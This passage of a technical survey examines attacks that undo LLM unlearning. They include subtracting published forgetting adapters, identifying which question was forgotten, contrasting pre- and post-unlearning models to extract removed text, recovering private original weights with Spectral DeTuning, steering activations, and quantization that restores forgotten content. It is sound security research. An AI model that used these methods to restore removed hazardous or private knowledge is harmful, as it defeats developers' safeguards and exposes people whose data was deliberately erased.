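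$U$ doesn't always have an inverse. In the toy case with $\lambda_1=1$, the first entry of $U$ is zero, so multiplying by $U$ zeroes the first row of $W_0$, and nobody can recover that row from $U$ and $UW_0$. With $\lambda_1=3$, the entry is 0.5, and the holder can recover the row by doubling it. Real modules probably fall in between, with some directions shrunk so far that the inverse would magnify rounding errors along with the knowledge.

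### Reading the purpose of an adapter

An adapter also says something about what the developer wanted the model to forget. Since $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is the exact difference between the model before and after unlearning, a holder can study the change without any noise from other training. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits the update into at most $r$ parts:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

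Each part responds to inputs along $v_i$ and changes the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The toy adapter has one part, whose $v$ is $(1,0,0)^\top$, the forgotten question.

In real models, the directions are harder to interpret but still carry information. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studied how weights change when models are trained to refuse unsafe requests. The strongest singular directions of these changes had a large effect on a layer's response to unsafe inputs and little effect on its response to safe ones. In a test with an unlearning objective, this difference grew during training. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It matched the singular directions of a fine-tuned model's weight changes to words without using any of the training data. For a model trained to recognize flowers, the top matches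 included "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia".

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what an adapter does from its file alone. Their method first computes the singular value decomposition of $BA$, the product of the adapter's two matrices, then trains a classifier on many adapters whose purpose is known. A developer who tried to hide an adapter's purpose by replacing $B$ and $A$ with $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$, for any invertible $G$, would leave the product, and therefore the decomposition, unchanged.

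On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 89.6 at recognizing facial attributes from image adapters, but only 61.3 at recognizing which emotions a language adapter's training text expressed. A language adapter's file alone is therefore weak evidence about its training text, at least with this method. Someone who also has the model can do much better.

Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a model's internal activity along the singular directions as it reads and writes. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer and record the normal range of activity along each direction during ordinary conversations. They then flag any text that produces activity outside that range. The method flagged 91.0% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of answers on harmful topics from a model trained to block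 them. It flagged only 36.2% for a model that had unlearned the hazardous material behind WMDP. In each case it flagged fewer than 2% of the ordinary conversations.

A holder who doesn't know what the developer removed can look at the conversations with the most extreme activity. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. This works only if the forgotten subject appears in the conversations. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) also doesn't need the original training data, but it compares activity inside the two models instead of their weights. It trains a small network on about 200 million tokens of unrelated text to find features that are stronger in one model than in the other.

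None of these experiments used a published forgetting adapter. Such an adapter would give cleaner directions, because a rank-8 adapter has at most eight in each matrix.

### Finding the forgotten question

*FUMA*, a student project at Stanford by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, tested whether someone could name the exact question that a model had unlearned. The team used low-rank adapters to make 258 unlearned models from Llama-2-7B, most of which had forgotten a single question-answer pair. Some questions were about TOFU's invented authors and others about real public figures. The attacker gets the unlearned model and a list of possible questions, without the answers.

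The best attack measures how sensitive the model's loss on a question is to small changes in the weights, separately for the adapter's matrices and for the rest of the model. It then picks the question with the highest ratio between the two. Mou and colleagues think this works because unlearning raises the loss steeply at the forgotten question while leaving similar questions almost untouched. The attack responds to this steepness, which can't be seen from the loss alone.

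With five candidates, guessing is right 20% of the time. The ratio attack was right for 99% of the 101 models in this test, and for 98% with 1,000 candidates. In a further test on 30 models, the attacker had to search 2,878 questions about public figures instead of a short list. The attack first picked the three most likely people, then the most likely question about them, and found the right question 90% of the time. Attacks that used only the models' answers or output probabilities did hardly better than guessing.

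Computing the ratio requires separate adapter matrices, but someone with only the fused model can still measure the sensitivity of the ordinary weights. In the five-candidate test, using only the weights outside the adapter identified the right question 32.7% of the time. Comparing the losses of the original and unlearned models, without access to their internals, identified it 49.3% of the time. Someone who also has the published adapter can subtract it from the fused weights, reattach it as a separate module, and use the 99% attack.

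The tests gave the attacker unusually favourable conditions. Each model was trained 600 times on the one question-answer pair it had to forget, because with fewer passes it tended to keep giving the original answer. Almost all the tests used the same unlearning method on the same base model. Forgetting more pairs didn't help to hide them, and the attack's confidence was higher when a model had forgotten 20 pairs about one subject. The attack finds only the question, but someone who has both the fused model and the adapter can subtract the adapter and ask the resulting model for the answer.

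### Extracting text by comparing the two models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, asked whether having both models reveals more of the forgotten text than having the original alone. Their attacker knows the beginning of a forgotten passage and wants the rest. For each next word, the attack combines the two models' probabilities:

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{after}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}}).$$

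If $w=1$, this is just the original model. A larger $w$ gives more weight to words whose probability fell during unlearning. Suppose unlearning lowers one word's probability from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves another's at 0.3. With $w=2$, the score is $p_{\text{before}}^2/p_{\text{after}}$, which is 0.8 for the first word and 0.3 for the second, so the attack chooses the first word even though the second was more probable under the original model. To avoid nonsense, the attack considers only words that are at least slightly probable under the original model.

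The main experiments used the retrained reference as the "after" model. Before unlearning, the small language model Phi-1.5 exactly completed 10.1% of the passages to be forgotten from MUSE's news articles. Combining the original model with the retrained reference raised this to 22.4%. For Llama-2-7B the increase was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%. Wu and colleagues also made up 1,000 medical records and removed 100 of them. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth could extract 14 of those records from the original model and 21 using both models.

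Most forgetting adapters don't produce anything as clean as a retrained reference. When Wu and colleagues tried gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, with and without retain terms, the exact-match rate rose from 7.0% to between 7.3% and 9.0%, or one to eight more answers out of about 400. The smaller gains could easily be chance. These methods also change the model in ways unrelated to the forgotten text, which makes the comparison less informative. A better forgetting adapter would therefore reveal more, and the attack would work best if the adapter matched the retrained reference exactly.

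Wu and colleagues found few effective defences. Adding unrelated training data, even ten times as much as the forgotten data, reduced the extraction only slightly. Adding enough noise during training prevented most of the gain in extraction but ruined the model's performance on the retain set.

### Removing the direction instead of the adapter

With both models, a holder can also look for the directions along which unlearning changed the outputs and remove those. Zhong and Raghunathan do this while the model is running. Whenever the activity $a$ goes outside its normal range along a direction $u$, they replace it with

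$$a-(a\cdot u)\,u,$$

which has no component along $u$. On Zephyr-7B after unlearning on WMDP, they report recovering 76.9% of the original performance on biosecurity and 38.6% on cybersecurity. These are presumably shares of the lost score, because 38.6% of a typical original score would be worse than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed. The Harry Potter model resisted the treatment, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to deeper changes to its knowledge.

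The difference probably depends on how each model forgets. The Zephyr model had gone through RMU, a method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as pushing the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random vector. The paper compares the result to a backdoor, in which words from the forget set trigger a disturbance that hides the knowledge. If the disturbance lies along a few directions, removing those directions lets the rest of the model work again.

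Removing a direction doesn't help when the adapter has cancelled the answer itself. In the toy case, $u$ is the first position, and the adapter has already set the first answer to zero, so removing $u$ leaves it at zero. Subtracting the adapter restores the 1. Someone who has the adapter should therefore start with subtraction, and would need to remove directions only if the fused model had changed in a way that made subtraction unreliable.

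### Is publishing the adapter worse than doing nothing?

If the original weights are already public, subtracting the adapter gives an unwilling holder only what they could already download. The adapter can still do harm by helping people identify what the developer wanted to hide. Suppose a hospital's model has learned some patient records, copies of it are in circulation, and the developer publishes an adapter that removes one patient's record. Someone with the original model, who previously had little reason to ask about this patient in particular, can now test a list of names against the adapter and question the original model about the best match. Mou and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it.

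For that patient, publishing the adapter could well be worse than doing nothing. Careless holders will apply it and stop repeating the record, but it reveals the name to unwilling ones. Combining many people's requests in one adapter might make each harder to pick out, although Mou and colleagues' results on larger forget sets give no particular reason to expect this. They only tested larger sets about a single subject.

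The tradeoff is different for hazardous knowledge. A developer who removes knowledge about pathogens will usually say so, and anyone who wants it already knows what to ask. Comparing the two models might reveal a few more passages, but the small gains for gradient ascent and NPO suggest this risk is minor. Publishing the adapter would then add little risk, and it would give people who already have the model a way to remove the knowledge.

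Publishing an adapter is most damaging when the developer has kept the original model private and released only a fused model. If the adapter is published later, anyone can subtract it from the fused model to recover the original, and can use it as a guide to the original's most sensitive contents. The developer couldn't rely on a watermark to trace who had done the subtraction. Lv and colleagues designed one that remains detectable when someone applies an adapter with its sign reversed, but subtracting an adapter from a model that already contains it removes the watermark along with the adapter's other changes.

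## Can the fused update be removed when the adapter was never published?

A fused matrix is the sum $W_0+M$, where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix and $M=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is the adapter's update. Someone who has only the sum can't separate the two, because countless pairs of matrices have the same sum. But if the original weights are public, they can download those and ignore the fused model. Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, which appear in many unlearning experiments, both have public weights.

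Some holders of the original weights $W_0$ will want a descendant of the fused model because of what it learned later. $W_0$ alone isn't enough to remove the unlearning from it, because subtracting $W_0$ from the descendant, $W_0+M+D$, leaves the unlearning update $M$ mixed with the later training $D$. If they can also get the fused model from before the later training, they can subtract $W_0$ from it to get $M$, then remove $M$ from the descendant as they would a published adapter.

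### One before-and-after pair

Suppose the developer never released the original weights, but several companies have their own descendants of them. The developer sends all of these companies the same forgetting adapter in confidence, and each one fuses it and publishes the result, $W_0+D_i+M$. If the first company had also published its model before fusing, anyone can compute

$$(W_0+D_1+M)-(W_0+D_1)=M.$$

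Subtracting this $M$ from any of the other models gives $W_0+D_i$, which is that company's model without the forgetting. The first company's earlier version already contains the forgotten knowledge, so the pair is mainly useful for restoring that knowledge in other models, some of which may be much more capable.

Such a pair could easily become public by accident, for instance if a download site keeps old versions of its files. The difference between the two versions includes small rounding errors from both. Since $M$ has rank at most $r$, someone with both versions can filter out most of these errors by keeping only the $r$ largest singular components of the difference. The method fails if each company trains its own forgetting adapter, because the pair then reveals only the first company's update.

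The difference between two versions of a model may also expose the forgotten data itself. *WARP* (2025) describes an attack that removes from this difference the directions that the unlearned model still uses for the retain set and keeps those that were active before unlearning. The attack then searches for a training example that would explain what is left.

### Separating what several models share

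Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that a holder may not need a before-and-after pair at all. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts from several fused models that share the same original weights but have different low-rank updates:

$$F_i=W_0+M_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The attacker has the matrices $F_i$ and nothing else. The method looks for one shared matrix $W$ and $n$ low-rank matrices that together reproduce them:

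$$\min_{W,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert F_i-(W+M_i)\rVert^2\qquad\text{with rank}(M_i)\le r.$$

Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem has an exact solution if the other half is held fixed. The method therefore alternates between them:

1. Take the average of the fused matrices as the first estimate of $W$.
2. Subtract the estimate from each $F_i$ and keep the $r$ strongest parts of the singular value decomposition. This gives the best available $M_i$.
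3. Subtract each $M_i$ from its $F_i$ and average the results to get a new estimate of $W$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

The method treats each layer separately and never runs the model, so it needs no text or images. Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of desktop graphics cards can process Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, in under five minutes.

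With high-rank updates, the alternation can be slow and inaccurate. Horwitz and colleagues therefore start with a rank limit of 1 for each $M_i$, so that the method finds the largest changes first, and double the limit whenever progress stalls. In their test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, over 95% of the layers reached a very small error with this schedule, compared with under 40% without it.

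The attacker also has to know the rank of each update. Subtracting one fused model from another cancels the original weights and leaves $M_i-M_j$, whose rank is at most $r_i+r_j$. Each pair of models gives one such constraint, and the method chooses the smallest ranks that satisfy all of them. This estimate was correct in all of the hundreds of combinations tested. Subtraction also reveals a model with different original weights, because its difference from the others has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues used this to identify a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 among models based on version 1.5.

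### Three releases of the nine-weight model

In the toy case, suppose the developer publishes three fused models, each of which has forgotten a different question:

$$F_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad F_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad F_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their average is $\frac23$ of the identity matrix. Subtracting this from $F_1$ leaves $-\frac23,\frac13,\frac13$ on the diagonal. The largest of these in size is $-\frac23$, so the best rank-one estimate of $M_1$ has $-\frac23$ in the first entry and zeros elsewhere. Removing it from $F_1$ gives $\frac23,1,1$. The other two releases give the same numbers in a different order, and averaging all three gives

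$$\frac13\left(\frac23+1+1\right)=\frac89$$

in each diagonal entry. The next round gives $\frac{26}{27}$. The error falls to a third of its size each time, so after ten rounds it is below 0.00001, and the estimate is practically the identity matrix that the developer kept private.

With only $F_1$ and $F_2$, the answer is ambiguous. The identity differs from each of them by a matrix of rank one, but so does $\text{diag}(0,0,1)$, the diagonal matrix with those entries. The same problem arises with any two releases, because $W_0+M_1+M_2$ fits as well as $W_0$ does:

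$$F_1-(W_0+M_1+M_2)=-M_2,\qquad F_2-(W_0+M_1+M_2)=-M_1.$$

The false solution is the model with both updates applied, which in the toy case has forgotten both questions. A third release rules it out. For larger matrices, three releases are also enough in principle if their updates act along unrelated directions and the weights are stored exactly.

### Results on image and language models

In practice the method needed more than three fine-tuned models. Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark with four groups of 15 fine-tuned models each. One group starts from a vision transformer (ViT), which classifies images, and one from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other two start from Mistral-7B, one trained on example conversations and the other on preferred answers. The benchmark covers 544 layers of the original models. For each experiment, they drew a random subset from a group and repeated the draw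 ten times.

The scores below are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over layers. A score of −16 means a typical error of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Original model | Fused models used | Error of one fused model | Error of their average | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
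| Mistral-7B, example conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preferred answers | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Simple averaging barely helps, while Spectral DeTuning recovers the original weights almost exactly. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a measure of visual difference, images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model differed from the original model's by 0.514, while images from the recovered model differed by 0.009. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a public site where hobbyists share them, so the researchers did not control how they were trained.

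An attacker can't measure these errors directly without the original weights, but they can check how well the decomposition reproduces the fused models. In the Stable Diffusion test, this fit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error, so the attacker should be able to use it to judge whether the attack has worked.

Higher ranks make the attack harder. With five ViT models, the score worsened from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, which is about as bad as using a fine-tuned model unchanged. A second set of runs did better at rank 32, with a score of −9.6. The method recovered Mistral's much wider matrices almost exactly even though the adapters had rank 64, so the rank limit depends on matrix size. It also worked on six Stable Diffusion adapters with ranks from 8 to 100, although the image difference rose to 0.073.

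The reported precision seems inconsistent with fused models stored in bfloat16. A score of −22 means a typical error of about $10^{-11}$, far smaller than the usual gaps between bfloat16 values, so the test must have used fused weights stored at much higher precision. With 16-bit files, rounding errors could be as large as many of the changes the attacker is trying to separate. Using more models would average out some of this noise, and rounding the final estimate to the nearest bfloat16 values could remove more, but the attack would still be less reliable than the table suggests.

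### Would it work on forgetting adapters?

Horwitz and colleagues tested adapters for image classification, personalized image generation and alignment (training a model to follow human preferences). They didn't test forgetting adapters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. The method doesn't depend on what an adapter was trained to do, so the mathematics also applies to forgetting adapters. The practical difficulty is finding a suitable set of models.

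If each release forgets something different, as in the toy case, an unwilling holder hardly needs the attack, because they can ask $F_2$ the question that $F_1$ has forgotten. Spectral DeTuning would be most useful against a developer who removes the same knowledge from every release with a separately trained adapter, for example when publishing a chat model, a coding model and a medical model from one private original. The holder couldn't get the forgotten answers from any of these models, but might be able to use them together to recover the original weights, which still contain the knowledge.

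The attack needs the adapters' updates to differ, but adapters trained to forget the same material may have similar updates. The Mistral results are encouraging for an attacker because the attack worked even though the training data overlapped heavily, with each model in a group learning from a random 80% of the same dataset. Low-rank adapters also start from different random values of $A$, so separately trained ones are unlikely to act along exactly the same directions. The attack could still do worse on real forgetting adapters.

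The attack certainly fails if every release contains the same forgetting update. Suppose the developer fuses one forgetting adapter $M$ into the original and trains all later versions from the result, with further low-rank updates $N_i$. Then

$$F_i=W_0+M+N_i=(W_0+M)+N_i.$$

The method recovers the part that the releases share, which is now $W_0+M$. No number of additional releases will separate $M$ from $W_0$, because someone whose original weights were $W_0+M$ and who used no forgetting adapter could have published exactly the same files.

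In the toy case, suppose the developer publishes three models that all blank the first entry, and one also blanks the second entry while another also blanks the third. The method finds $\text{diag}(0,1,1)$ as the shared matrix, so the first answer stays hidden. A developer who handles deletion requests one after another, always starting from the latest release, gets the same protection only for the first request. The later updates can be removed by subtraction because the earlier releases are public.

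This ordering is easy for the developer, who only has to fuse the forgetting adapter before making any other versions and keep the original weights private. However, any fault in the forgetting, such as lost general ability, carries over to everything built on the fused model.

### Scrambling the weights

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against their attack, though they suggested that a change in training might one day make it require an impractical number of models. Two later methods may help, although they were designed to stop people from merging a developer's models by averaging the weights. PaRaMS, from *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025), and MergeLock, from *Model Unmerging* (2025), both move a model's weights far from those of its relatives without changing its answers.

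Both take advantage of the fact that different weights can compute the same thing. An attention layer, for example, multiplies its input by a value matrix $V$ and then by an output matrix $O$. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$(OT^{-1})(TV)=OV,$$

so the developer can store $OT^{-1}$ and $TV$ instead of $O$ and $V$. MergeLock's version of $T$ reorders and rescales the layer's internal dimensions, among other changes. In the test reported in *Model Unmerging*, the distance between two models' value and output matrices was 114.9 with MergeLock and 9.6 with PaRaMS.

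If a developer used a different secret $T$ for every release, two fused models would no longer differ by a low-rank matrix, and Spectral DeTuning would fail when applied directly. An attacker might get around this by working with the product $OV$, which does not depend on $T$. Low-rank updates to $O$ and $V$ change that product by a matrix of rank at most $2r$, so in principle the attacker could separate the products instead of the matrices. Neither the defence nor this workaround seems to have been tested in weight recovery.

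*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that PaRaMS and MergeLock don't suit adapter-only releases because they have to transform a model's full weights. This limitation doesn't affect a developer who publishes fused models.

*TrustErase* (2026) protects only a secret matrix, which all layers share and which sits between the two halves of each adapter used for unlearning. Before the adapters are published, this matrix is absorbed into the halves. In the paper's tests, an attacker with the published adapters couldn't reconstruct the matrix. But someone who has the adapters doesn't need the matrix to undo the forgetting, because multiplying the published halves already gives the full update.

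### Reversing the change while the model runs

Someone who has only one fused release can't recover the original weights by any of these methods, but they may still recover some answers by changing the model's internal activity as it runs. In 2026, an independent tester tried this on LUNAR, an unlearning method that retrains a single matrix in one layer. LUNAR pushes the activity caused by forgotten questions towards the activity that normally leads to an answer such as "I don't know". The change it makes to the matrix turned out to be almost rank one, although LUNAR doesn't use a low-rank adapter.

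The tester used Llama-2-7B after LUNAR had made it forget some fictional legal contracts. The unlearned model answered correctly on the first try about 5% of the time. Using both the original and the unlearned weights, the tester found the strongest direction of the weight change and removed it, which raised first-try accuracy to 100%.

The tester then repeated the attack without using the original weights or their knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. At each of the 32 layers, they compared the model's average activity on questions it refused with that on questions it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed. It also pointed in almost the same direction as the difference found from the weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical directions. Removing this direction at half strength raised first-try accuracy to 45%.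 The model gave plausible but wrong answers at lower strengths and produced garbage at higher ones.

This attack needs the forgotten questions but not their answers. It worked because LUNAR left the earlier layers unchanged and hid their output at a single point. The tester tried the attack on only one dataset and one changed layer, and thought that spreading the change over several layers might make it much harder to find.

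A second attack trained the unlearned model with reinforcement learning. For about 30% of the questions, the model already gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts, so the training had correct answers to reward. After five passes of training, first-try accuracy reached 60%. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the one LUNAR had altered, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid the redirection instead of undoing it. However, the tester had to reward each attempt by comparing it with the correct answer, which an attacker looking for unknown information wouldn't have.

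Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that one direction per layer can undo much of the forgetting, even when that direction comes from different facts. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its fictional authors, and then trained each model to say it didn't know when asked about 1% of them. After unlearning, the models' activity had changed little in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and most of the change was near the end.

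To find the direction, the researchers made a second copy of the pre-unlearning model forget a different group of authors. They averaged the difference in activity between the pre-unlearning model and this copy at each layer, using only English questions about the second group. Subtracting this average, called a steering vector, from the first unlearned model's activity brought back about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also worked for questions in the other languages, while random directions of the same size had much less effect.

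Xiang and colleagues also tested Gemma after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO. The best recovery scores were 42–81% for gradient ascent and 51–69% for NPO, depending on the language. They chose the strength of the steering using the forgotten questions and their answers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker could expect. The unlearning changed all of the models' weights, so the results don't directly show how well steering would work against a low-rank adapter.

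The method also requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone with that model can query it directly. Someone with only the fused model could fine-tune it on new invented facts, unlearn them in a copy, and use the difference between the two models as the steering vector. The original vector worked on authors that weren't used to make it, so this one might too, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test this. If it fails, the holder can still fine-tune the fused model.

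## Does quantization erase the forgetting?

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, shrinks a seven-billion-parameter model from about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight to about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Many people quantize the models they download, and most of them are careless at worst.

4-bit quantization can bring back most of what a model had forgotten, though the effect is very large in some experiments and absent in others. With a forgetting adapter, the outcome probably also depends on whether the holder merges the adapter into the model before or after quantizing.

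### Rounding weights to a grid

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to study this effect in detail. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind NPO.) The simplest kind of quantization rounds every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

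Here $N$ is the number of bits, $\Delta$ is the quantization step, and the maximum is over a group of weights that share one step. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight in the group is 200. At 4 bits the step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56, and only weights between −0.78 and 0.78 become zero. Below, a "cell" is a range of weights that all round to the same value.

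Unlearning usually changes the weights very little. The common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B, because faster unlearning tends to badly damage the model. The retain term limits the change further. Zhang and colleagues argue that most weights therefore stay in their original quantization cells, so the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

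They write that a change must exceed the quantization step to make a difference, and in the example they put the limit at half a step, 12.5. Neither figure is a real threshold. If weights are spread evenly within their cells, a change of size $|\delta|$ carries a weight into the next cell whenever the weight was within $|\delta|$ of the boundary. The share of weights that move is therefore

$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}\qquad\text{for }|\delta|<\Delta.$$

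In the example, a change of 1 moves 4% of the weights to a different cell at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. A change of 12.5 moves half of them at 4 bits, and a weight is certain to move only if it changes by at least a full step. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that accounts for quantization, notes that a change of less than half a step may well leave the weight in the same cell.

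When rounding does change a weight, the weight jumps by a whole quantization step. If 4% of the weights jump by 25, the average change is 1, which is what the unlearning intended. So under these assumptions rounding doesn't shrink the update on average, but it adds noise by replacing many small changes with a few large ones at more or less random places.

Whether the forgetting survives that noise depends on how many weight changes push an output in the same direction. Suppose $k$ weights feed one output, their inputs have equal size, and all the changes push the output the same way. The combined effect grows like $k|\delta|$ and the noise like $\sqrt{k|\delta|\Delta}$, so the ratio of effect to noise is about $\sqrt{k|\delta|/\Delta}$. With 4,096 weights, the effect is more than six times as large as the noise if each change is a hundredth of a step, but smaller than the noise if each change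 is a ten-thousandth of a step.

Real weights are less favorable to small updates than this arithmetic assumes. If one unusually large weight sets the quantization step for its group, most of the others may lie near the middle of the range that rounds to zero, so a small change would leave them all at zero. The changes also won't all go in the same direction. The arithmetic shows only that tiny updates can survive 4-bit rounding, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

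### How much came back

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on the two MUSE datasets. They ran each method alone and with each of two retain terms, the ordinary retain loss and the penalty on drift in the model's output probabilities. The table gives the verbatim memorization scores for the Harry Potter books.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
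| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 8 bits, almost none of the forgotten knowledge returned. At 4 bits, three of the four models could again continue long stretches of the books, while the retrained reference scored 13.6. At full precision, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, averaged over the methods with a retain term. This rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

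That 83% is a share of the quantized original's score, not a recovery rate in the sense used so far. For gradient ascent with the drift penalty, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 89%. The 89% is the unlearned model's score after quantization, 75.6, divided by the original's score after the same quantization, 85.3. Measured against the unquantized original, the recovery rate is 72%. Their choice makes sense for judging how much of the forgetting survives, since quantization damages the original too. A holder who wants the text itself would care more about the 72%.

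On the news articles, three of the four quantized models scored within one point of the quantized original's 34.2. Their retain-set scores also improved. Gradient ascent with the drift penalty had cut this score from 55.2 to 23.1, and quantization raised it to 45.8, close to the quantized original's 48.2. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because rounding away an update should undo its side effects along with the forgetting.

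GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantization methods, use a sample of general text to reduce the damage from rounding, but on the news articles both gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. Because the sample is general text, reducing the damage on it does not specifically preserve the forgetting.

The effect was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about 200 famous people. After unlearning with gradient ascent, quantization raised the question-answering score from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 for the original model. After NPO, the score rose only from 36.1 to 42.7.

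Plain gradient ascent scored 0.0 at every precision, but only because it had broken the model. RMU, which pushes internal representations towards a random vector, saw its verbatim score on the books rise from 14.2 to 50.5 at 4 bits, while its retain score rose from 0.0 to 41.8. Some of that recovery must come from the model regaining its ability to write, but 50.5 is far above any score the retrained reference reached.

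### Larger updates and what they cost

If small updates are the problem, the obvious remedy is larger ones, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate to 0.0001, ten times the usual value. To limit the damage, it first measures how strongly the forgetting loss depends on each module of the network, such as an attention block, and then trains only the modules with the highest scores. In the experiments on the books, these were the top 1% or 10%.

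SURE did stop the verbatim text from returning. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty, the verbatim score on the books was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. With NPO and the retain loss, it was 0.0 at both precisions.

SURE substantially lowered some retain and truthfulness scores. After quantization, the retain score for gradient ascent with the drift penalty was 35.5 with SURE and 51.3 without it. When gradient ascent used the retain loss instead, SURE lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the results depend heavily on the settings. Choosing which modules to train helped overall, since training every module at the higher rate reduced the retain score to almost zero for three of the four methods.

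SURE also preserved the forgetting of the books' wording better than the forgetting of their facts. With NPO and the drift penalty, the quantized model scored 36.9 on questions about the books, slightly more than the 34.2 it scored without SURE. It could no longer recite Harry Potter, but it answered questions about the story as well as the original model, which scored 36.8 after quantization.

### Does an adapter survive better?

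Abitante and colleagues propose low-rank adapters as a way to make large updates. They argue that because an adapter can change each matrix only along a few directions, it does less damage to the rest of the model and allows a higher learning rate. The developer can enlarge the update further with the scaling factor $\alpha$ and can restrict the update to certain layers.

The higher learning rate is weaker support for this than it looks. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each trained number by roughly the learning rate in an early step, so full-parameter training at 0.00001 moves each weight by about 0.00001. With an adapter, $B$ starts at zero, so the first change to a weight is the change in $B$ multiplied by entries of $A$. If the rank is 16, $\alpha=r$, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the entries of $A$ are around 0.01, each product is about 0.000001. The sixteen products sum to at most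 about 0.000016, or about 0.000004 if their signs are mixed.

An adapter's first steps can be smaller than those of ordinary training, even at ten times the learning rate. Later steps grow as the two matrices grow, and a higher rank or $\alpha$ also makes steps larger. The final update may well be larger than in ordinary training, but this would have to be measured, because Abitante and colleagues report test scores instead of update sizes.

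Their experiments used Llama-2-7B and the MUSE data, with adapters on all linear layers. They searched ranks from 16 to 128, values of $\alpha$ from half to twice the rank, and learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007, training for 5 or 10 passes over the data. They merged each adapter into the model and then rounded the merged weights to 8 or 4 bits. The table shows the scores on the books, with full precision first and 4 bits second.

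| Method | What they trained | Verbatim score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 99.7 → 94.8 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | All weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 68.7 → 53.8 |
| | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.0 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | All weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO, retain loss | All weights | 54.6 → 41.2 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
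| | Adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO, drift penalty | All weights | 51.4 → 38.7 | 60.3 → 48.5 |
| | Adapter | 16.8 → 17.0 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

The adapters' forgetting clearly survived quantization. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty, the fused and quantized model reproduced almost none of the books' text, and its retain score was close to the quantized original's. It scored 0.0 on questions about the books, below what a model never trained on them would score, so if anything it forgot too much.

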